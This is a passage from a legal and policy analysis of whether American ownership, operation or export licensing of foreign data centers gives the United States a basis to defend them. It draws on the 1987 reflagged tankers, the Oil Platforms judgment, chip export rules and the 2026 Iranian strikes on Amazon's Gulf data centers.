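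Aim would be easier to prove for a data center, however. Its location is fixed, so an attacker can program a weapon to hit that building, and would struggle to explain repeated hits on one company's sites as chance. Even so, an attacker that deliberately hit an American company's building might have meant to hurt the host country, or might claim that the building served a military purpose. Public threats against American companies would help show that the United States was the target, though the Court gave such threats little weight in the tanker case. Three months before the *Sea Isle City* was hit, Iran's president indicated that Iran would attack the United States if it did not leave the region. The Court said that his statement could not prove that Iran was behind any later attack.

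### How grave the attack must be

The Court held in 1986 that only "the most grave forms" of force are armed attacks. It applied that test again in 2003 and found that the incidents up to the first platform strike, on October 19, 1987, did not amount to an armed attack, even taken together. It said that the mining of a single warship might justify self-defense, but it rejected the claim about the *Samuel B. Roberts*, partly because the United States had not proved that Iran laid the mine.

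Green pointed out that the Court accepted in principle, by adding the incidents together, that several small attacks could amount to one armed attack. Israel, Britain and the United States had made this argument, but the Security Council had not accepted it. Nobody has established how many attacks it takes, or whether attacks by unconnected groups count toward the total.

The United States rejects the gravity test. Lawfare's *Cyber Operations and the New Defense Department Law of War Manual* quotes the American position that self-defense "potentially applies against any illegal use of force". *Regulating Armed Reprisals* (2020), a law journal article, also challenges the test and notes that prominent states dispute it. The main objection is that the test bars a state from using force to stop small attacks. Judge Bruno Simma wanted to allow limited, proportionate force in response. Ochoa-Ruiz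 and Salamanca-Aguado thought the victim should go to the Security Council instead, but any of the five permanent members can veto action there, so the victim might get no help.

The dispute matters for data centers because a strike can be militarily small and still very disruptive. A drone that wrecks a cooling system at night might kill nobody but interrupt banking and hospital services across several countries. The Court has not said how to weigh such harm. On the American view, the attack would not need to be especially grave to justify self-defense.

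But the American view concerns only how large an attack must be. Even without a gravity test, the United States would still have to show that the attack was on itself, and paragraph 64 remains an obstacle to that.

### What the response may hit

A state that has suffered an armed attack may use only force that is necessary and proportionate. The United States asked the Court to allow it some discretion in judging what was necessary. The Court refused, calling the requirement "strict and objective".

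The United States produced documents from the *Iran Ajr* and the Reshadat complex to show that Iran used the platforms for military purposes. Iran admitted having some soldiers and equipment on Reshadat but said they were there to defend it against Iraq. The American evidence did not convince the Court, which noted that the United States had offered none for the platforms it attacked in April 1988.

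The Court also noted that the United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about mines and attacks on shipping, but apparently never about the platforms. American forces had also attacked the second Reshadat platform as a "target of opportunity" outside their original plan. Both facts suggested that the United States had not considered it necessary to destroy the platforms.

For a patron that wants to avoid escalation, the safer target can be harder to justify legally. The United States reduced the risk of a wider war by attacking a platform instead of the missile sites on Faw, but an attack on the launch sites would have been easier to defend legally as necessary to stop more missiles.

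The Court said the October 1987 strike might have been proportionate if the United States had proved the rest of its case. It found the April 1988 strikes disproportionate, judging them as part of Operation Praying Mantis, which had destroyed Iranian warships in response to a mine that killed nobody.

The United States wanted the Court to weigh its response instead against the further attacks that the response was meant to prevent. Taft repeated the argument in a 2004 article, writing that a proper assessment would consider whether an attack was part of "an ongoing series" and how much force would deter the next one. The U.S. State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) quotes the article in defending the war with Iran.

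Taft had a point, because a response limited to the size of the last attack may do nothing to stop the next. But a test based on deterrence has no clear upper limit, since each new attack can serve as evidence that the previous response was too small. If a strike on a data center destroyed some servers and injured nobody, the Court's approach would justify little force in return, while Taft's could justify much more if other strikes seemed likely.

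Green also objected that the Court, by requiring the United States to show that the platforms were legitimate military targets, mixed the rules on when a state may use force with the rules on how it must fight. He would have considered the nature of the target as part of necessity. Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado were less troubled, since both governments had accepted that the targets had to be military. A response to an attack on a data center would have to meet this requirement too, so destroying one of the attacker's civilian data centers would be hard to defend.

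### What corporate nationality allows a state to do

If a state wrongs a foreign citizen or company, the rules of diplomatic protection let the victim's state of nationality take up the claim, but only by peaceful means. That state can protest, negotiate, seek compensation or go to an international court that has jurisdiction. The company must usually try the courts of the responsible state first.

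The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules on diplomatic protection in 2006 and defined it as diplomatic action or other peaceful means. The Commission had rejected an early proposal by its rapporteur, John Dugard, to allow force to rescue citizens in narrow circumstances. A state that wants to use force must therefore justify it as self-defense or under another part of international law.

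A company normally has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated and has its registered office. The leading authority is the World Court's 1970 judgment in *Barcelona Traction*. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders who, it said, owned most of a Canadian company that ran electricity businesses in Spain. The Court dismissed the case because the harm was to the company, and normally only Canada could claim for that.

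Kuwait benefited from a similar rule when it incorporated Chesapeake Shipping. But the tankers became American only through registration, and no such register exists for buildings. Incorporating an American company to own a data center therefore makes the owner American, but the site remains part of the host country's territory.

An American technology company may not even have that advantage. If it holds a foreign data center through a subsidiary incorporated in the host state, the subsidiary normally has the host's nationality. Under *Barcelona Traction*, the United States could not usually bring a claim for the subsidiary's losses just because its parent was American. An investment treaty may give the parent its own right to compensation, but that right, too, is pursued through legal claims, not military action.

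### Harm to Americans and their property

In the platforms case, the United States argued that Iran had threatened its essential security interests by endangering American lives and causing the government and its citizens "severe financial losses". The Court still required proof of an armed attack on the United States.

The United States has long claimed that self-defense can cover the rescue of its citizens abroad. It justified its failed 1980 mission to free the hostages in Tehran as self-defense, according to *The Protection of Nationals Abroad* (2024). Some lawyers argue instead that a short rescue mission does not violate the UN Charter because it does not threaten another state's territory or independence. Few accept this view, and American practice contradicts it, according to the same article.

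Even if one accepts the American claim, it justifies force only until the people have been rescued. It might cover a mission to free engineers held hostage at a data center, but it would not cover retaliation for destroyed servers.

The United States has also treated attacks that killed Americans in other countries as attacks on itself. In its April 2026 statement, the State Department listed what it described as a long series of Iranian armed attacks, including a 2019 rocket attack in Iraq that killed an American contractor and another on the American embassy in Baghdad. Just Security objected that the statement did not show how the listed attacks were attributable to Iran, apart from the seizure of the Tehran embassy.

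Most of the attacks the State Department listed were against soldiers, diplomats or government facilities. The list mentions plots against private citizens but no attacks on commercial property, even though the strikes on Amazon's data centers came the month before. This omission is only weak evidence of the American position, because the statement mainly defended a decision to go to war in February, before those strikes. Still, it suggests that the United States would have a better case for self-defense if an attack killed Americans at a data center than if it only destroyed an American company's equipment.

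### When the host asks for help

Article 51 also allows collective self-defense, in which one state uses force to help another that has suffered an armed attack. The Court held in 1986 that the victim must consider itself under attack and ask for help. In the platforms case, the United States mentioned attacks on other countries' ships but did not claim to be defending those countries, so it had to prove an attack on itself.

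The United States could also have justified striking the platforms as a defense of Kuwait, if Kuwait had asked for armed help. The *Sea Isle City* was in Kuwaiti waters, and missiles had also hit Kuwait's coast and oil terminal. The tanker's flag would then have mattered less, but the United States would still have had to prove that Iran fired the missiles and that striking the platforms was necessary. Kuwait would also have had to call itself the victim of an Iranian armed attack, though it had responded to earlier missiles by expelling diplomats. Formally defending Kuwait would also have been hard to reconcile with Washington's insistence that it was only protecting American ships.

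Collective self-defense is a much better legal basis for defending a data center than American ownership. A missile strike on a data center is an attack on the host country's territory, whoever owns the building. If the attack is grave enough and the host asks for help, the United States may use force in its defense, but that force must be necessary and proportionate, and it must be reported to the Security Council. The United States could do the same for a locally owned data center, so American ownership adds nothing to the legal right.

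But the host decides whether to ask. It may fear that American retaliation will bring more missiles, or it may want air defenses but no strikes on the attacker. If the host refuses, the United States must rely on the weaker argument that it was itself attacked.

An ally's request does not justify using force if there has been no armed attack. The State Department said that the United States was fighting Iran in 2026 both at Israel's request and in its own defense. It argued that the new operations needed no separate justification because they continued a conflict under way since at least June 2025. Just Security replied that the statement identified no Iranian attack on either country after June 2025, and that a state already in a conflict must still show that force is necessary and proportionate. The statement appeared days before a May 1 deadline for congressional approval of the war (Lewis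 and Zengerle, 2026, *US legal adviser says Iran war justified by Tehran’s ‘aggression’ over decades*). Just Security noted that if the conflict had been continuous since June 2025, the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit had expired long before.

If the State Department is right, the United States would not need to decide whether a strike on a data center was an attack on the United States if it was already fighting in the war, because it would already claim a right to use force. The question matters more when the United States is outside the war, as it said it was in 1987.

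### What the United States has promised its hosts

A right to help an ally does not oblige the United States to use it. Its commitments to host states vary widely, and none of those below depends on who owns the asset:

| Host | Form | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| NATO members | Treaty, 1949 | An armed attack on one in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all; each takes the action "it deems necessary" |
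| Japan | Treaty, 1960 | Both act against an armed attack in territory that Japan administers |
| Bahrain | Executive agreement, 2023 | Both meet immediately to plan a response to outside aggression |
| Qatar | Executive order, 2025 | The United States regards an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to its own peace and security |
| Saudi Arabia | Strategic Defense Agreement, 2025 | The White House summary described closer defense cooperation but no mutual defense clause |

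The NATO and Japanese treaties are the strongest because the Senate approved them and they cover attacks on the host's territory. They therefore cover a data center in Germany or Japan even if it has no American owner. Each government still decides what action to take, so even these treaties do not guarantee a military response to every strike.

The Gulf commitments are weaker in form. President Trump issued the order on Qatar in October 2025, a few weeks after an Israeli strike on Doha. It promises "all lawful and appropriate measures", including military ones if necessary, and directs American officials to keep joint plans with Qatar for a rapid response. The Senate did not vote on it, and a later president could revoke it. An American order also cannot create a right of self-defense under international law. The United States could still act in self-defense only if Qatar suffered an armed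 attack and requested help, or if the United States itself suffered an armed attack.

The Saudi agreement followed in November 2025. The White House said it would strengthen deterrence, make it easier for American defense companies to work in the kingdom and bring in Saudi money to help cover American costs. None of these is a promise to fight. The United Arab Emirates, another important host for American cloud companies, has been a "major defense partner" since 2024, a status that carries no such promise.

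The Qatar order is the most relevant to compute because it covers attacks on the country's "critical infrastructure" as well as its territory. A large data center could plausibly qualify, whatever its owner's nationality. The United States made this promise directly to the host country. In 1987 it avoided making such a promise to Kuwait by promising to protect American ships instead.

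## What American ownership or operation changes for a foreign data center

The American promise to Qatar covers critical infrastructure regardless of who owns it. American companies own or run many data centers abroad, and the US government regulates the advanced chips inside them. These ties give the United States some of the powers it had over the reflagged tankers, but a data center can have one tie without the others because its parts can belong to several countries at once.

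### The layers of a data center

The campus that the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced in Abu Dhabi in May 2025 shows how American and foreign roles can mix in one project. It is planned to have a capacity of 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster of AI chips that will cost $30 billion, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The project's leader is G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

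Khazna, a G42 company, is developing the site, as The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reported. Verdict named OpenAI and Oracle as the companies that would manage operations. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), a press release, described the power supply and the intended customers. Together these accounts give the following picture:

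| Layer | At Stargate UAE |
|---|---|
| Land | Emirati territory |
| Building | Khazna, an Emirati developer |
| Power supply | Nuclear, solar and gas |
| Chips | Nvidia products, subject to American export rules whoever owns them |
| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle, both American |
| Staff | The announcement set no citizenship requirement |
| Customers | Large American cloud companies and approved providers, which can serve Emirati users |
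| Model weights | The developer of each model |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere, so the weights can be worth more than the machines that hold them.

Each layer faces a different danger. Smugglers want the chips, spies want the model weights, and a missile would destroy the building and the chips together, whoever owns them. An attacker can also shut down the whole site by hitting a power station or transmission line, without touching anything American. The *Bridgeton* had its own engines and could keep sailing after it hit a mine, but a data center depends on the host country's power grid and usually on its water and cables too.

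### A site that an American company owns and runs

Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain are closest to what most people would call American. Amazon owns the business, operates the equipment and rents computing to customers, so Washington can give orders to a company based in the United States. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, American authorities with the proper legal process can make a provider hand over data it controls, even if the servers are abroad.

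This power covers the company but not the site. The host country's police can enter the data center under local law, its regulators can close it, and its government can expropriate it, though that government may then owe compensation. The US government could have requisitioned the tankers in a crisis, but it has no similar power over a building in Bahrain.

American ownership brings one clear advantage under the export rules. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it saw a high risk that chips sent there would be diverted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent that is, though the exporter must still report the shipments.

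That test is stricter than the one Chesapeake Shipping, the tankers' owner on paper, passed in 1987, because ship registration generally depends on the registered owner and not on who is behind it. The chip exemption depends on where a company has its headquarters, so a paper company would probably struggle to qualify. The same rule classifies Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries by their parent, since export law is meant to reach whoever is behind a company.

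The exemption makes it easier for an American company to equip a foreign site, but it contains no provision on whether the United States will defend the site afterward.

### A host-owned site that an American company runs

The reflagged Kuwaiti tankers had American captains and, on paper, an American owner. Stargate UAE has an Emirati developer, and only its operators are American.

Official descriptions of the UAE campus leave the division of authority between G42 and the American companies vague. According to the Commerce Department's release, G42 would build the campus and operate it "in partnership with several US companies". In the same release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centers and offer American-managed cloud services. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes American companies and G42 building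 and operating the campus together. These descriptions are compatible if OpenAI and Oracle run the Stargate cluster while G42 keeps a role in the wider campus.

The US government made the supply of chips depend on who operated the data centers. Under a condition quoted in The National (2025), advanced data centers in the UAE would get authorization only if they worked with operators and cloud providers that the US government had approved. The examples were Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud division. The Commerce Department said the two countries would also strengthen checks on customers' identities. An American operator can do those checks day to day because it decides which customers get accounts and can see unusual patterns of use.

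A data center's operator is something like a ship's master, though with weaker authority. A master's command comes from maritime law, and foreign governments normally have no competing claim to jurisdiction on the high seas. The operator's powers come from a contract that the owner can decline to renew and the host government can override by changing its law.

The Emirati government decides where the campus goes. According to The Straits Times, Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after Iran started firing at the Gulf states, and were considering spreading the later phases across the country. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under continuous review. American officers in the Gulf in 1987 could change a reflagged tanker's route. The American operators in Abu Dhabi can advise on the site, but the land and the national air defenses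 are Emirati.

The customers are mixed too. The 2025 announcement reserved the campus's computing for the largest American cloud companies and approved providers. But Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to advanced models. So an American-run site may do much of its work for the host state.

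### Host-owned chips under an American license

A data center whose owner, operator and customers are all foreign can still be subject to American rules because of its chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi AI company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised to monitor compliance.

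The department did not list the requirements, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much control the licenses give Washington. By contrast, anyone could read the crew, ownership and inspection rules for American ships. Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) proposed making the license requirements public.

The general law is clearer. American export rules apply to a controlled chip for its whole life, as Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*, a law firm's guide, explains. A foreign company that only rents out space for someone else's servers can be liable if it ignores signs of a violation. The rules reach foreign companies in three main ways:

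- **Resale and relocation.** The owner may need a new license to move a chip to another country or hand it to another company in the same country.
- **Use after a violation.** If people know that someone exported a chip illegally, they may not buy, store, finance, service or use it. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability.
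- **Chips made abroad.** Washington also claims authority over some products that never enter the United States, if their makers used American technology.

Civil fines can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, and criminal penalties include up to 20 years in prison. A company can also lose the right to receive American exports, which is probably the most serious penalty for a firm like G42 because it will want newer chips as its existing ones age.

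Just as Chesapeake could not move its ships to another flag without American permission, G42 cannot freely send its chips to another country. But a license does not put anyone on site who must follow Washington's orders. If a licensee breaks the conditions, Washington can fine it, prosecute it or refuse further exports, though it may have no practical way to stop the chips from running. The UAE's ambassador in Washington confirmed in May 2026 that the first batch had arrived, and American leverage over that batch now depends mostly on the UAE wanting more.

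Washington's leverage over future shipments may also have weakened. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (August 2026) reported that the administration had significantly relaxed AI export controls on the UAE. They thought it was unclear what the United States had received in return. The UAE had earlier agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers.

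### The worldwide licensing plan and the rule that replaced it

For a short time in early 2026, Washington considered extending this control almost everywhere. Existing rules required licenses for about 40 countries. Under a draft that Capacity's *Washington* (2026) described on March 6, companies anywhere in the world would have needed American approval to buy advanced AI chips. The draft set out stages according to the size of the purchase:

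- Purchases of up to 1,000 GB300 chips would have gone through a fairly simple review.
- Buyers planning larger clusters would have needed clearance before they could even apply for a license. They might have had to disclose their business models or accept visits from American officials.
- Foreign firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their government to Washington, according to a document that Freifeld described for Reuters.
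- For 200,000 chips or more, Washington considered requiring the buyer's country to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees.

Those guarantees would have been a condition for exporting the chips, so the buyer's side would have given them to Washington. They were not American promises to protect the buyer. Commerce Secretary Lutnick used similar language in May 2025, when he said the Abu Dhabi agreement contained "strong security guarantees to prevent diversion of U.S. technology". In these deals, security mostly means keeping chips and computing away from China.

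The department withdrew the draft on March 13, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), and an official said the discussions had been preliminary. No worldwide licensing requirement replaced it. The rule of November 19, 2026, also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier worldwide scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and no administration enforced.

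The November rule restricts chip exports based more on a data center's customers than on its location. An exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that supplies a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide, so it covers data centers in the UAE even if new chips now reach Abu Dhabi more easily. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

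Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. By Nvidia's published figures, that is about 760 of its H100 chips, a 2022 model. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work among linked sites.

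If a site starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold after delivery, its owner or operator needs a license, even if they had nothing to do with the original export. Sites that were already doing so have 90 days to get a license or face restrictions on future chips. The department also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under American export rules.

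The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Commerce Department had decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing over the internet was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent time on chips it could not buy. The new rule restricts such rentals but does not ban them all. According to Morrison Foerster, some of the rule's statements about whether earlier arrangements were legal are open to challenge.

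In 1987 Washington controlled the tankers' cargo so that it could assure Iran and Iraq that the ships carried no contraband. The chip rules have a different purpose, which is to keep computing from American rivals, including Iran. They provide no assurance that a data center isn't helping the host's armed forces or the American ones, so its compliance would give an Iranian commander no reason to spare it.

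The November rule also deleted the AI Diffusion Rule's export control on model weights. That control would have covered the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 calculations. Other U.S. laws still protect trade secrets and restrict dealings with sanctioned groups.

### Compute inside an American military base

The United States could also put chips on one of its bases abroad, where it would control entry, guard the equipment and choose the staff. If the armed forces owned the machines, an attack on them would hit American military property and probably American troops. Washington would then have a much stronger claim that the United States itself was the victim than if a private company owned them.

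Even so, the base would normally remain the host's territory. At Guantánamo Bay, the United States has "complete jurisdiction and control" under a 1903 lease, while Cuba keeps "ultimate sovereignty". Most hosts concede far less. They let American forces use a site, agree on which country will try soldiers accused of crimes, and can often end the arrangement. The United States left its naval base at Subic Bay in 1992 after the Philippine Senate rejected a new treaty.

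A military base is better suited to a government's own computing than to a commercial cluster. Civilian customers would depend on a military site, and engineers from the host country might need American clearance to enter it. A cluster as large as Stargate UAE would probably use far more power than the base around it, so it would still depend on the host country's grid.

Being close to a base brings little of this legal benefit. Two people familiar with the Abu Dhabi project told Reuters that the campus was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. The campus is not part of the base, and having American soldiers nearby does not change its legal status. But it shares some of the danger of being near the base, because Iran repeatedly fired on Gulf states that host American forces, and Al Dhafra was among the targets.

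### Data embassies

A data embassy gives a government special legal rights over computers in another country. Estonia set up the best-known one under an agreement signed with Luxembourg in June 2017. Estonia runs much of its government online, and large cyberattacks in 2007 showed how much it depended on its networks. It now keeps copies of important state records in a data center owned by Luxembourg's government, so that it can continue to govern if it loses its systems at home.

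Luxembourg owns the building, and Estonia controls its servers and data. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian space without permission, and the equipment is immune from search and seizure. The two governments needed a separate agreement because the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the treaty that protects ordinary embassies, did not clearly cover a room of servers with no diplomats.

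The agreement with Luxembourg is the nearest thing to a flag for a data center, because it creates a public legal status that the host has promised to respect. It differs from a flag in two ways. The protected space is still part of Luxembourg, just as an embassy is still part of the country where it stands. The agreement also binds only the two governments that signed it, so it keeps Luxembourg's police out but creates no new obligation for a third country that might attack the building.

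Data embassy status does not oblige the guest state to defend the site. Under ordinary embassy law, the host must protect the premises from intrusion and damage, and the United States would similarly look to the host to protect a data embassy in the Gulf. An attack on it might still strengthen an American claim of self-defense, because the equipment would belong to the US government.

Giving the same status to a site like Stargate UAE would be harder. Estonia's servers hold government records, while OpenAI and Oracle are private companies. Courts generally give even a foreign state's property less immunity when the state uses it for business. A host could still grant private companies legal privileges by treaty or by its own law. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would let foreign governments and some cloud customers keep data in the kingdom under foreign law. The draft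 dealt with which country's courts and officials could reach the data and did not offer military protection.

### How the arrangements compare with the tankers

The table compares the five data center arrangements with the tankers on the features that made the ships American. It assumes that the United States is the guest state in the data embassy and owns the equipment there, and that the armed forces own the equipment at the base.

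| Arrangement | Recognized American status | American owner | American command | American jurisdiction | American control | Promise of defense attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflagged tanker, 1987 | Yes | On paper | Yes, one captain per ship | Strong | Strong | Yes, by Navy policy |
| American company owns and runs the site | No | Yes | Yes | Over the company | Partial, through the company | No |
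| American company runs a host-owned site | No | No | Partly, by contract | Over the operator and chips | Partial | No |
| Host-owned chips under license | No | No | No | Over the chips | Partial, over transfers and customers | No |
| Compute inside an American base | Partly, as military property | Yes | Yes | Shared with the host | Strong | Not in writing, but likely in practice |
| Data embassy | Yes, but only between guest and host | Equipment only | Yes | Strong over equipment and data | Strong inside the protected space | No |

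The export license and the American operator mainly give Washington some control over who uses the computing, and they can do this well without making the site American. A data embassy mainly provides legal status. A base provides some of both, though much of its value comes from its soldiers and military equipment and would be the same without the chips.

A foreign data center owned entirely by an American company has no more recognized American status than Stargate UAE, which has an Emirati owner. By contrast, registration made the tankers American even though Kuwait was still their real owner.

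None of the three commercial arrangements includes a US promise or duty to defend the site. In 1987 the Navy already had a policy of protecting American-flag ships, and Kuwait could claim that protection by registering its tankers in the United States. A company that buys a data center in Abu Dhabi or supplies one with chips has no similar policy to rely on. The United States would have to make a new promise, and it would need the host's consent to put air defenses around the building. The Navy did not need consent from Iran or Kuwait to escort a tanker in international waters.

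## The March 2026 strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Iran responded by firing hundreds of drones and missiles at neighboring countries, several of which hosted American forces. On March 1, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the UAE run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Soon afterward, a drone strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. According to *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), this was the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centers.

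Amazon's ownership did not prevent the strikes. Their legality depends mainly on whether anyone was using the sites for military work, which is still not publicly known.

### The damage and the outages

Amazon said drones directly hit two of its buildings in the UAE. In Bahrain, one came down close to a data center. The strikes damaged the structures and cut the power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis written that month, noted that the Bahrain drone might have narrowly missed the data center or been meant for another target. The two strikes in the UAE are therefore better evidence that Iran was aiming at Amazon.

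The outages mostly affected civilians. SMEX, a digital rights group, listed the delivery and taxi platform Careem, the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay, and the business software provider Snowflake as affected. Some people in the UAE could not use their banking apps. Fortune (2026) described the disruption in the first days as localized and limited, and quoted an IT professor who said Amazon generally set up its services so that losing one data center would have little effect.

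That was true of a single data center, but the attacks continued. Amazon groups its data centers into regions, each divided into availability zones. A zone is one or more buildings, far enough from the other zones that a fire or power cut should not stop them all. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. One of the later strikes on Bahrain came a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*.

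Fighting resumed in July after a ceasefire, and the Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Nobody could confirm this at first. European satellite images later showed damage at two sites, in the towns of Askar and Zallaq. ICT Business reported these images along with dates from a nonprofit that tracks armed conflicts.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Event |
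|---|---|---|
| March 1 | UAE | Drones hit two Amazon data centers |
| Early March | Bahrain | A drone strike nearby damaged a third |
| March and April | Bahrain | Further attacks; a second zone failed and the region went offline |
| July 18 and 21 | Askar, Bahrain | Two strikes on a site that houses Amazon equipment |
| July 24 | Zallaq, Bahrain | Strike on another Amazon site |

Amazon gave up on part of the damaged infrastructure on September 15, six and a half months after the first strikes. Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that the company could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones. The damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones, more than the system could withstand. Most customers had already moved to other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still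 reach.

Work continued on the other two Emirati zones. Amazon said it was replacing equipment in the UAE and would report progress in the coming months, but customers in Bahrain would have to wait until early 2027 for further news.

### Iran's reasons

Over the year, Iran gave several reasons for the strikes. In March, state television said the Guards had attacked the Amazon sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. On March 11 the Tasnim news agency, which is close to the Guards, published a list of regional sites it called "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) counted 29 targets, including sites owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir.

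In July Iran said it had struck Amazon again because the company provided cloud services for American military intelligence. It also called the attack retaliation for an American strike on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026).

By November Iran was openly threatening economic harm. Mohsen Rezaei, head of its Supreme National Security Council, said attacks on data centers in the region could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century", according to *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026).

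Of these reasons, only support for military operations could make a data center a lawful target. Retaliation for a strike on a power plant does not change what a data center does, and economic damage alone is not enough because the legal test requires a military advantage.

### Did the United States respond?

American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5. Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, described the bombing as a response to the attacks on Amazon. According to SMEX, one of the sites reportedly had links to the Revolutionary Guards. CNN also wrote that the United States had responded, but mentioned an attack on only one Iranian data center.

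None of these accounts cites an American statement connecting the Tehran strikes to Amazon, whereas in 1987 Reagan told Congress that he had attacked an oil platform because of the missile that hit the *Sea Isle City*. By the time of the Tehran strikes, the United States had already been bombing Iran for five days and might have chosen the same targets anyway.

Nicol-Schwarz and Lim (2026), in *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, reported ten consecutive nights of American strikes after fighting resumed in July. US Central Command said the strikes were meant to reduce Iran's ability to attack commercial shipping, a reason that would have been familiar in 1987.

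### When a data center becomes a military objective

The UN Charter governs whether a state may use force, while the law of armed conflict governs how states fight and binds the aggressor and the victim equally. A data center could therefore be a lawful target even for a country that had no right to start the war, and the host state would still have the right to defend itself.

Under the law of armed conflict, every object is either civilian or a military objective, and attackers may aim only at military objectives. The accepted definition comes from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined that treaty, but the same rules bind them as customary law. An object has to meet both parts of the definition:

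1. It makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. "Purpose" means planned future use.
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Whether a commercial data center is a military objective usually depends on its present or planned use. An ordinary data center is not a military objective by nature, and it is unlikely to be one by location unless it stands somewhere like a military base. Putting chips on an American base would therefore make attacks on them easier to justify.

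Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Just Security argues that such a contract does not make every building the companies own a target. To be a target, a data center must be serving the military, or the attacker must have firm grounds to expect that it will. A military contract does not show which of a large cloud company's hundreds of data centers the armed forces use.

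The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), an article by two professors at the US Military Academy, gives contracts more weight. It argues that a contract for the military use of a data center's equipment can be enough to show planned use, even before any armed force uses it. The two positions are closer than they appear, because a contract for particular equipment is much stronger evidence of how a site will be used than a general agreement with its owner. The article also suggests that unusually powerful computers might qualify as targets because of what they could do for an enemy. That would be a serious problem for large AI clusters, whose computing power would be useful to almost any modern military. The professors caution against presuming that any data center is a target.

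The table applies the test to some possible uses, drawing on both articles and on lawyers interviewed by The Intercept.

| What the site does | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Serves banks and delivery apps; its owner has a Pentagon contract carried out elsewhere | Civilian |
| Stores personnel records for government park rangers | Civilian |
| Trained a model before the war that an army now uses, but no longer works on it | Civilian, unless it has another military use |
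| Is fine-tuning a model that an army is using in its operations | Possibly a military objective |
| Processes intelligence or helps plan current operations | Military objective, if losing it would hinder the enemy |
| Has equipment set aside by contract for future military use | Disputed; depends on how firm the plan is |

Lawyers also disagree about how backups affect the second part of the test. If an army keeps the same data in several places, destroying one copy may achieve little. The Lieber Institute article concludes that there might then be no definite advantage, and so no lawful target. UNIDIR says the attacker should assess the advantage without considering backups. Just Security says there is still an advantage, but a small one, which makes it harder to justify much harm to civilians.

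### What is known about military use of the Amazon sites

No public evidence shows that any armed force was using the Amazon sites in the UAE or Bahrain when the drones struck. UNIDIR, Just Security, and Moffet and Travers all reached this conclusion. The lack of evidence does not prove that the sites were civilian, because armies and cloud companies usually don't disclose where they run military work.

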